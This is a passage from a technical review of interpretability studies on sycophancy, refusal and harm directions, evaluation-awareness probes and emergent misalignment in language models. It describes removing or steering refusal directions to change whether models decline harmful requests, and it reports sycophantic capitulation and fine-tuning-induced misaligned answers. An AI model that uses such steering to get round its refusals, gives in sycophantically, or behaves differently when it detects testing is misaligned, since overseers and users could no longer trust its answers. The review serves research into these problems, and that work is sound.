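The other natural test used SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which users repeatedly press a false belief. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed new directions from these conversations. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. Both effects are small, although the first is much larger. The number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement. Neither direction affected praise.

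All the directions came from the end of a reply, after the text already contained the agreement or flattery. It may be harder to find a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give in. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged correct answers with phrases such as "Are you sure?" and recorded activations just before the model replied. In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it, but 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. The same procedure had an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting whether the user had objected. Both models are small, and larger ones may represent the decision more clearly.

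### Were praise and agreement ever one behaviour?

The results for praise are the clearest evidence of independent control, but they may be weak evidence that a single behaviour is fragmented. A model can flatter someone while correcting them, or agree without a compliment, so separate directions for praise and agreement are not surprising. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and distinguished sycophancy towards a user's positions from sycophancy towards the user as a person. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. On average, the experts considered both unwarranted praise and giving up a correct answer sycophantic, but they disagreed considerably about the list as a whole.

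The two types may not vary together across models either. Ye and colleagues report that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, and the least sycophantic on another, which tests emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. One model's position in two rankings is weak evidence, but it is consistent with "sycophancy" covering different behaviours. A more demanding test of fragmentation would compare cases that most people would call the same behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim for different reasons.

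### Three reasons to agree

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tried to separate such reasons. They described three people who give in to others, one because they want harmony, one because they seek approval and one because they fear conflict. They also described a balanced, honest person. They gave Gemma-2-9B each description as a system prompt, followed by one of 948 situations that put it under social pressure, such as a manager asking it to approve misleading results.

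The replies were hard to tell apart by their text. A language model asked which of five descriptions was behind each reply was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One of the five described someone who resists sycophancy. Inside Gemma, linear probes perfectly separated the three modes and the neutral condition from layer 14, the earliest tested, onwards. Jain and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a family of distinct modes that produce similar text.

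The prompts alone could produce this separation. Each mode had its own fixed system prompt, and the activations came from the last token before the reply. A probe therefore only had to distinguish four fixed texts, which the text classifier was not given. Three paraphrases of a single description would probably separate just as well. Training the probes on one wording of each description and testing them on another would show whether they detect more than the wording.

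Jain and colleagues ran a different control, with 80 new scenarios and no descriptions of a personality. New probes trained on these scenarios separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. But each mode had its own kind of scenario. The harmony scenarios involved a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, the approval scenarios offered a reward such as a promotion, and the conflict scenarios contained someone hostile. A probe could therefore separate the modes by detecting hostility or a promotion, even if the model always gave in for the same reason or never gave in.

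Transfer from the original prompts to these scenarios is a better test, because the texts share little wording. Accuracy was only 35% at layer 18 and 45% at layer 22, where guessing would give 33%. Jain and colleagues then standardised the activations in each set separately, to remove the constant effect of having a personality description. Accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, although layer 22 was the best of six layers and the test had only 60 scenarios. This transfer may come from shared subject matter, because the description of the person who fears conflict and the matching scenarios both mention backlash and confrontation.

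The directions are fairly similar. At layer 18, the average shifts from the neutral condition had pairwise cosines of 0.63 to 0.87. Part of this similarity may come from the design, because measuring all three shifts from the same neutral condition can by itself produce a cosine of about 0.5. Jain and colleagues describe a dominant sycophancy direction that all three modes share.

Jain and colleagues' interventions don't settle whether the modes are separate. Removing a mode's main directions had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. Of 96 attention heads, 26 mattered at least 1.5 times more for the harmony mode than for the other two, but none was specific to either of those, so the harmony prompts may simply be easier to disturb. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to steer the model from one mode to another.

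### Separable labels, shared control

Perfect separation between two forms of sycophancy is compatible with almost completely shared control. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, a probe could tell factual from opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 1.00 in both Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The steering results were very different. The table shows how far each vector could move the rate of each form, in percentage points:

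| Model | Vector from | Effect on factual sycophancy | Effect on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 68 | 82 |
| | Opinions | 64 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 22 | 19 |
| | Opinions | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the two vectors were nearly interchangeable, with a cosine of 0.84. The probe separated the two forms perfectly, but it may have detected only whether the conversation was about a fact or an opinion. A model can represent that difference without having two ways of giving in.

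In Llama, the cosine between the opinion and factual sycophancy vectors was −0.11, and the paper concludes that the two forms have distinct representations. But only the opinion vector was selective. The factual vector changed opinion sycophancy almost as much as factual sycophancy, so the results don't show a double dissociation. The factual vector also had a weak effect, perhaps because it was poorly estimated.

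Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions could look like one behaviour in Gemma partly because the replies are phrased alike. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies detected sycophancy almost as well as the activation probes did, with AUROCs of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions. If both kinds of reply tend to begin with "You're right", a vector that promotes this opening would increase both, because a model that has started that way will usually go on to agree. Steering only after a fixed, neutral first sentence would show whether the vectors still affect both kinds of sycophancy.

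## Refusal and harmful requests

A chat assistant may decline a request because the request is dangerous, lacks a necessary detail, or requires something the model can't do, such as listening to a recording. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that in each of 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, one direction controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests too.

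Later studies tested whether other refusals depend on the same direction, and whether the model represents harm as a single concept. The answers depend on whether researchers compare directions or steer the model with them.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. For each one, they averaged the activations just before the reply for 32 prompts that call for a refusal, and subtracted the average for 32 harmless prompts. Seven of the categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

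In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and Joad and colleagues describe values of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. Clustering separated the seven safety categories from the four about missing information or ability. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 among the seven, 0.64 among the four, and 0.42 between the two groups.

Sampling noise can't explain values this low. When Joad and colleagues drew repeated samples from one category, the average cosines between the resulting directions were 0.96 to 0.99. Overlap between samples inflated these figures somewhat, because some categories had fewer than 50 prompts and each sample used 32. But a split-half test on a much larger pool of refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones still gave 0.92. Subject matter doesn't obviously explain the low values either, since every category covers many subjects,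 and politics and law came up in all 11.

The harmless prompts are a bigger problem. Ten of the 11 categories drew them from one pool in the WildGuardMix dataset, and a shared comparison set can by itself produce a cosine of 0.5. For pairs that share the pool, the average cosine between safety refusals and the other categories is 0.47, so it is no evidence that the two groups have anything in common. The average within each group is higher, so the categories in each group probably do share something.

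The similarity between the groups also depends on where the prompts came from. The four non-safety categories all come from a dataset called CoCoNot. The table shows how similar their directions are, on average, to safety directions from each source:

| Source of the safety prompts | Source of the harmless prompts | Average cosine with the four non-safety directions |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |
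| SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |

The cosine is low when the safety prompts and the harmless prompts come from the same dataset. In the other rows, the safety direction and the four non-safety directions also contain whatever distinguishes one dataset from another. The 0.24 is also consistent with measuring the directions from the same harmless prompts. If the harmful WildGuardMix prompts are half as far from the harmless prompts as the CoCoNot prompts are, and the CoCoNot prompts are equally far from the harmful and harmless prompts, the expected cosine is 0.25.

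Still, the type of refusal matters more than the dataset. CoCoNot's safety category is closer to the four SorryBench categories (an average of 0.85) than to the rest of CoCoNot (0.64).

### One trade-off, several styles

Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the strengths they chose, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost all prompts, harmful or not. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen refusing only about half of the prompts. Overall, the directions had more similar effects than we might expect from their cosines alone.

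Similar results at full strength are weak evidence for a single mechanism, because any two directions that cause universal refusal will look alike even if they work differently. Results at lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, all the directions made Gemma refuse 91% to 99% of the harmful prompts. The four non-safety directions also made it refuse 38% to 40% of the harmless prompts, compared with 56% to 82% for the safety directions.

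The safety directions are therefore stronger, but they don't seem to offer a different trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. At a strength of 60, three of the four non-safety directions led Gemma to refuse 66% to 71% of the harmless prompts and 95% to 100% of the harmful ones. At a strength of 30, the directions for crime, hate speech and over-refusal had led it to refuse 65% to 66% of the harmless prompts and 95% to 98% of the harmful ones. With 100 prompts in each group, these differences could be due to chance. At a strength of 10, all 11 directions made Gemma better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and by similar amounts. It refused 89% to 97% of the harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of the harmless ones. Without steering, it refused half of each group, because Joad and colleagues had chosen the prompts that way.

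The directions did change the reasons the models gave. In one example, Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. Most of the safety directions led it to call the theft illegal or immoral. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort 25 steered replies per direction by the reason given. For two of the non-safety directions, all 25 of Gemma's replies cited a lack of ability, while safety was its most common reason for every safety direction. The pattern was less clear in the other models. In Llama, safety was the most common reason even for the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, accounting for 48% of refusals.

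Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions differ mainly in how the model refuses rather than whether it does. This conclusion depends partly on what counts as a refusal. Their classifier often counts a request for clarification as a refusal, although human raters disagreed about such replies, so "I don't understand" and "that is illegal" appear as the same behaviour in the refusal rates. A researcher who counted them separately would find that the directions control different behaviours.

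They also tested whether the style follows the type of refusal or the topic of the prompts. They rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction so that they kept their topic but invited another type of refusal, then recomputed the direction. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of replies citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites raised the number of replies in the target style by only 4 to 7, and two did not raise it. The "before" figures come from the unsteered model, so even the large rise doesn't show how much the rewriting changed the direction.

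Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them, because a direction for safety refusals accounted for most safety refusals but only some of the other refusals.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what causes the common effect. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and many are active only on text with some recognisable property, such as requests to transcribe audio. Two directions with a moderate cosine similarity may contain mostly the same features in different proportions.

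The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and listed the top 1,000. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. Joad and colleagues describe these shared features as a reusable core and the rest as specific to a style or subject.

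The overlap may be less impressive than it looks. Only a few features are active on any one token, so a list of 1,000 could include many that were never active on either set of prompts. If the ranking breaks ties in a fixed order, the same inactive features would appear on every list. Using the same harmless prompts for every category would also make the lists more alike, since a feature that is rarely active on those prompts tends to rank higher in every category.

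Shorter lists avoid the first problem. Joad and colleagues steered with the average direction of just ten features per category. This again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. Several of the highest-ranked features recurred across datasets, but it is unclear what they represent. A language model labelled one of them "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given examples from all the datasets, and "Unsupported modality request" when given only CoCoNot's requests for things such as images or audio.

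### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, gave each kind of refusal its own matched control instead of using a shared comparison set. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and format the same within each set. The model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer, for example because the person doesn't exist, and another because the request is unsafe or intrusive. The other two prompts are close variants of these that the model can answer.

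Across three models and a retrained version of each, the cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. This is better evidence of a shared direction than Joad and colleagues' cosines. The shared part seems to be close to the model's output, since it raises the probability of words such as "sorry" and lowers that of "yes" and "sure".

Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along a common direction. They define the common direction as the one halfway between the two, so this share is √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between them, and it adds no information beyond the cosine. The share would be 71% even if the two directions were perpendicular.

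Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. Those trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, about as well as they classified safety refusals. Those trained on knowledge refusals scored 0.95 to 0.96 on knowledge refusals but only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared part. Another possibility is that the knowledge probe learned to detect invented names and documents, which wouldn't help it recognise an unsafe request. A badly placed threshold could also explain the low accuracy, as it partly did for the deception probes that Cooney and colleagues tested. AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so they would separate this explanation from the other two.

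Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more, though much more so in the retrained Llama than in the retrained Gemma. In a matched pair of prompts, adding only the part specific to knowledge refusals made the reply sound more uncertain, and adding only the part specific to safety refusals made it refer more to safety. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then settles on the reason. This fits the finding that the parts specific to each kind of refusal separate mainly in the last layers, but the uneven transfer is already present in the early layers.

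### Harm or mere difference from the harmless prompts

A safety refusal depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful, and harm may itself be a bundle. Shah and colleagues used 55 probes, one for each kind of harmful content, and the probes' directions had an effective rank of 1 at the 95% threshold. This seems to show that harm is one concept. However, each probe compared ten harmful questions with the same ten safe prompts, so the common direction could reflect whatever is unusual about those prompts rather than harm, although sharing them can't by itself produce such a low rank.

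Some of their other results support the less interesting explanation. Shah and colleagues combined the probes into a single detector and tested it on harmful requests from another collection and on school mathematics problems. Its average accuracy across layers was 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. "Talal", "Halifax" and "Fairfield" were among the highest-scoring words on the weapons probe at one layer, and were also near the top for data theft at another. K-means clusters of the 55 directions matched the 11 broader categories of harm about as well as chance, with an average score of 0.0003 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

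Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, which seems to contradict a rank of 1. They suggest that each kind of harm may have a more complex representation than one direction. However, repeated probing gives this result even for a unified behaviour, as with INLP. The test was also easy because, with 20 prompts per probe, the test examples either came from about two prompts or were tokens from prompts the probe had trained on.

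Matched harmless prompts are the natural remedy. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used the same 11 broad categories but paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar form and topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis, and the harmless one asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They computed a direction for each category from 100 pairs, and a general harm direction from another 100 mixed pairs. They then subtracted the part of each category's direction that lies along the general one, which left a "category residual" perpendicular to the general direction.

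If harm were a single direction, the residuals should represent only subject matter. Park and colleagues tested this in three models by adding a residual to the activations for a harmless instruction and asking the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content greatly increased the share of "yes" answers, those for four other categories increased it less, and the remaining five had little effect. The categories ranked similarly in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

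Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harm as well as subject matter. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because a model that refuses pornographic requests will also refuse an innocent request if a residual makes it seem pornographic. Most residuals, when added at one layer, moved later layers' activations towards the general harm direction, and did so more than random perpendicular directions. The model may therefore detect several kinds of content separately and combine them into one judgement of harm later on. Park and colleagues don't report the effective rank of their 11 matched directions, which would be the best check on Shah and colleagues' result.

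### Judging harm and refusing

Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones gives a direction that mixes whether the request is harmful with whether the model is about to refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the two separately in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The harm direction separated harmful from harmless requests very well (d′ = 5), but its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.16. Some of this difference may be due to position, because the harm direction came from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction came from the point that determines the model's response.

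Steering also partly separates judging a request harmful from refusing it. In Qwen2.5-7B, Park and colleagues' residual for hate made the model judge 61 percentage points more of the harmless instructions harmful, but it refused only 1% of the harmless instructions. The residual for illegal activity raised harm judgements by 5 points and made the model refuse 7%.

In Joad and colleagues' data, models sometimes refuse harmless prompts. Subtracting the activations for answered harmless prompts from those for refused harmless prompts should give a direction for refusal without harm. In Gemma, this direction had a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which is computed from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Split-half cosines for the two directions were 0.77 and 0.92, so noise explains little of the gap. Much of what researchers call a refusal direction may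 therefore represent harm. Adding it could still cause refusals, because a model that mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one will decline it.

Mistaken refusals may also differ from justified ones, which would make refusal a bundle even within safety. Among harmful prompts, the direction from answered prompts to refused ones had a cosine of only 0.28 with the corresponding direction among harmless prompts. However, the low cosine might reflect some feature, such as alarming words, that the refused harmless prompts share and the harmful ones don't.

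### When two directions are independent

Changing an activation along one direction leaves its component along a perpendicular direction unchanged at the layer where the change is made, so researchers often treat perpendicular directions as separate mechanisms. But later layers transform the activations nonlinearly and can turn a change along one direction into a change along the other, as they did with Park and colleagues' residuals.

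In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) introduced a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer considered. They found that a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-of-means direction failed this test, because removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

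They then searched for directions that control refusal and nearly meet the criterion. They found several in each model they tested, and concluded that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal. They also found groups of up to five perpendicular directions in which every positive combination controls refusal. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seemed to support larger groups.

A direction could meet the criterion only because the model rarely uses it. If an activation hardly contains the direction, its cosine with that direction is near zero and will probably stay there whatever else a researcher removes. Requiring each direction to control refusal helps, but a direction may do so when researchers intervene on it and still play little part in ordinary refusals.

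These independent mechanisms also don't correspond to Joad and colleagues' categories. Wollschläger and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful requests. They optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their results suggest that several independent mechanisms can control one kind of refusal, whereas Joad and colleagues found that directions for different kinds of refusal all lead to much the same trade-off.

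## What can imitate unity or fragmentation

In all six cases, some of the results may have come from the data or the measurement rather than the model. Sampling noise can make one direction look like two, and a shared comparison set can make unrelated directions look alike. Wording, prompts, accompanying properties, training format and the level of measurement can also produce false results, and most of them can imitate either unity or fragmentation.

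### Wording

A probe that transfers from one set of statements to another may have learned which words go with "true". In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) estimated how far wording alone could explain Marks and Tegmark's results. Garg trained ordinary classifiers on the short runs of words and characters in each statement, without using a language model. A probe has to be more accurate than these classifiers before its accuracy is evidence about the model.

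The floor is close to guessing within most datasets, for example 0.46 for statements about cities. But it is 0.99 for "x is larger than y" and 0.97 for "x is smaller than y", because the number words largely predict the answer. A high score within either of these datasets is therefore little evidence that the model represents truth.

To judge transfer, Garg trained the text classifier on the same statements as the probe and tested it on the same new ones:

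| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Affirmative city statements | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

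The first two rows are good evidence of a shared truth signal, since wording is no help there. In the last two, the floor is well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. A classifier that has learned to answer "true" when the first number is the larger one gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The negated city statements repeat the affirmative ones with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a classifier that has memorised pairs of cities and countries gives the wrong answers. (This floor depends on the classifier, and a linear one scored 0.47.)

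A probe can therefore score far below chance even if the model doesn't have opposite truth directions. The 13B model's score of 0.07 could come from a probe that detects only which number is larger, but the 70B model's 0.55 can't come from that cue alone.

Wording can also produce false unity when the same cues occur in both domains. Garg examined published probes that predict a chat user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Text classifiers reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, in which language models played the users. For the three attributes where Garg could train on GPT-3.5's conversations and test on Llama-2-Chat's, the classifiers still reached 0.76 to 0.90, scores that would make a probe seem to have found something general.

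A shared prompt template can also imitate unity. Nyoma trained a probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B on lies about geography, and it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All the prompts followed one template, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure. A text classifier can expose such cues, but low accuracy doesn't rule them out, because a better classifier might find more.

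### The prompt around the examples

Researchers who want to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested often compare prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that describe ordinary use, or deployment. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) varied only these descriptions, writing six of each kind, combining them into 36 pairs, and using the same task text throughout. For example, one evaluation prompt describes a supervised trial monitored by an oversight team, and one deployment prompt describes an application calling the model for its users.

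Across ten models, directions computed from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Both halves use the same framings, so the first figure includes none of the variation that framing causes. A researcher who used it as a split-half reference would conclude that the model has many separate concepts of being tested, even though differences in framing could explain the gap.

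Noël found that 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all 36 pairs, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. These shares imply that two pairs with no framing in common should have a cosine of about 0.27. If they share the deployment framing, it should be about 0.27 + 0.32 = 0.59, and if they share the evaluation framing, about 0.67. Each pair shares neither framing with 25 of the other 35, the evaluation framing with five and the deployment framing with five, so the average cosine should be 0.375, which matches the measured value. Reusing one deployment framing therefore roughly doubles the apparent similarity.

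Fixed framing text can also make a behaviour look more unified than it is. A direction from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from all the tasks, because every task used the same framing text. Braun and colleagues' prompts with instructions produced similar agreement but did not make steering more reliable.

The choice of framing also affected comparisons between models. Noël scored each direction by the largest distance between its AUROC on a standard test set and 0.5 at any layer. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Two published studies had found opposite trends with size, and both correlations fall within Noël's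 range.

Noël recommends varying both framings and reporting every score. Even if models differ as much as published scores suggest, ranking them reliably would take about nine pairs. Another control is to shuffle the labels before computing the direction. For one of the two studies, directions computed from shuffled labels scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. They can score this high because the test set's two classes differ in many ways besides whether they are evaluations. One class consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël's conclusion is about the method and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

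### Properties that accompany the behaviour

A probe may also pick up a property that the model represents other than the intended one. Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* why accuracy can't reveal this. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. One probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N. The second probe gives reviews that praise the service at least 1 and the rest at most 0.5. Both probes therefore have an AUROC of 1 for T, but only the second probe's score changes when the opinion of the food changes.

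A measure has convergent validity if it responds to what it is supposed to measure, and discriminant validity if it doesn't respond when only something else changes. Klein trained probes to detect the opinion of the service in restaurant reviews, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training reviews, the opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein tested both kinds of validity with reviews that people had rewritten to change only one of these opinions.

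The most accurate probes passed the convergent test. Changing the opinion of the service moved their scores by 84% to 119% of the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. They did much worse on the discriminant test. Changing only the opinion of the food moved the score by 54% to 83% of that gap among Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, and by 25% to 63% for Gemma. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect. These results are based on 86 food edits, out of 210, that passed a check by two language models.

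Klein then tested whether the training data caused this dependence. Amazon reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but Klein selected training reviews so that self-reference went with negative opinions 90% of the time. Adding or removing a word such as "I" moved the sentiment score of equally accurate Qwen probes by 11% to 22% of the gap. Without this correlation in the training data, the net shift was at most 8%.

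After training on reviews in which opinions of food and service were uncorrelated, the shift shrank but didn't always disappear. In Qwen, it was still 2% to 28%. The directions for food and service also had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so the model may partly represent both as a single opinion of the restaurant. Training on uncorrelated data can therefore help distinguish false unity from real overlap.

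In a transfer test, a property that accompanies the behaviour in both domains produces false unity. If its relation to the behaviour reverses between domains, it produces false fragmentation. The secret-bit game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* is an extreme case of reversal. A probe trained only on conversations with allies ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards in conversations with rivals, which means it ranked the answer the game calls for almost perfectly. Adding conversations with rivals to the training data fixed this, but it also roughly doubled the number of examples, so separating the true bit from the answer the game calls for may not explain the whole gain.

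The tests by von Klinski and colleagues reverse the usual relation between truth and three such properties:

- Obedience: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is "(13)" and the wrong one is "[11]".
- Likelihood: the prompt contains worked examples that reward wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- A character's belief: the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.

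Editing texts is laborious, so Klein also tried choosing probes by their AUROC on examples where the two properties disagree. The candidates included probes trained after erasing the unwanted property. For the restaurant reviews, this selection method reduced the effect of food on the Qwen probe from 69% of the gap to 34% and lowered its AUROC by 0.007. Such examples aren't enough on their own, because a probe that detected only bad food would rank them perfectly.

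### The format of the training data

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared models trained on different such sets and found that the cosine similarities between their misalignment directions were mostly above 0.8. This suggests that the models share a single direction for misalignment.

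Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question how general this result is. They computed misalignment directions for models trained on a wider range of formats, and rewrote some of the chat data as code without changing its content:

| Base model | Training sets | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
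| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The direction for bad medical advice was more similar to the direction for strange tastes in music than to the one for the same medical content written as code. Format therefore seems to affect these directions more than subject does.

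An intervention also suggested this. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Removing random directions would help show how unusual that rise is. Noise might also lower some of the cosines. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, which may leave fewer misaligned replies for estimating a direction. Split-half references for each model would test this.

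*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports the other side with evidence from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three versions of it, trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice, shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the null model. But all three training sets consist of advice, so Li and colleagues would expect the same result.

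Nadaf's second experiment included code and used the model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each response twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the two passes gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

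That comparison makes the overlap look more impressive than it is, because subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. Nadaf therefore checked whether the reckless–cautious subspace just reflected style. Its shared core overlapped by only 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, so most of it reflected neither. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace had no effect. But removing the reckless–cautious subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning more generally.

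The two papers are compatible. Nadaf's domains differ in subject but use the same kind of prompt to describe the speaker, so comparing them doesn't test whether a different training format would produce a different direction. Training models on every combination of several subjects and several formats would separate the effect of subject from that of format.

The choice of test questions can also make misalignment look broader or narrower. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each question was from the training data. The further away a question was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Questions that resemble the training data would therefore make misalignment look more unified than it is.

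### Behaviour and activations

Grouping traits by how models behave can give a different result from grouping them by activations. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. In their main experiments, they used prompts and training to strengthen each of 24 traits in three models and measured how the other traits changed. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for traits that rise and fall together, to 19 of the traits and found the same three groups in every model. The first group contains power-seeking, narcissism and sycophancy. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user rise as punitiveness falls. The third combines honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

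They analysed activations for an earlier set of 24 traits, which had grouped into six factors in behaviour. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B-Base for each trait and averaged the change in its activations over 50 neutral prompts to get a direction for that trait. All 276 cosines between pairs of directions were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The directions shared an axis that accounted for about 52% of their length, which alone would give a cosine of 0.52² = 0.27. This axis probably reflects the effect of fine-tuning on any data rather than a trait common to all 24.

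With this axis removed, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed than random pairs. Only one of the six factors, labelled Empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Clustering the directions gave five groups that only partly matched the behavioural ones. The behavioural groups may still be real, since neutral prompts may not bring out the traits.

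The behavioural results also include a general effect of training. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned some models on data that wasn't meant to bring out any particular trait, and the models' traits still shifted. A trait's average change across runs that trained other traits predicted its change in a new run, whatever trait the new run targeted, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The pattern also depended on the training method, as the changes from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42.

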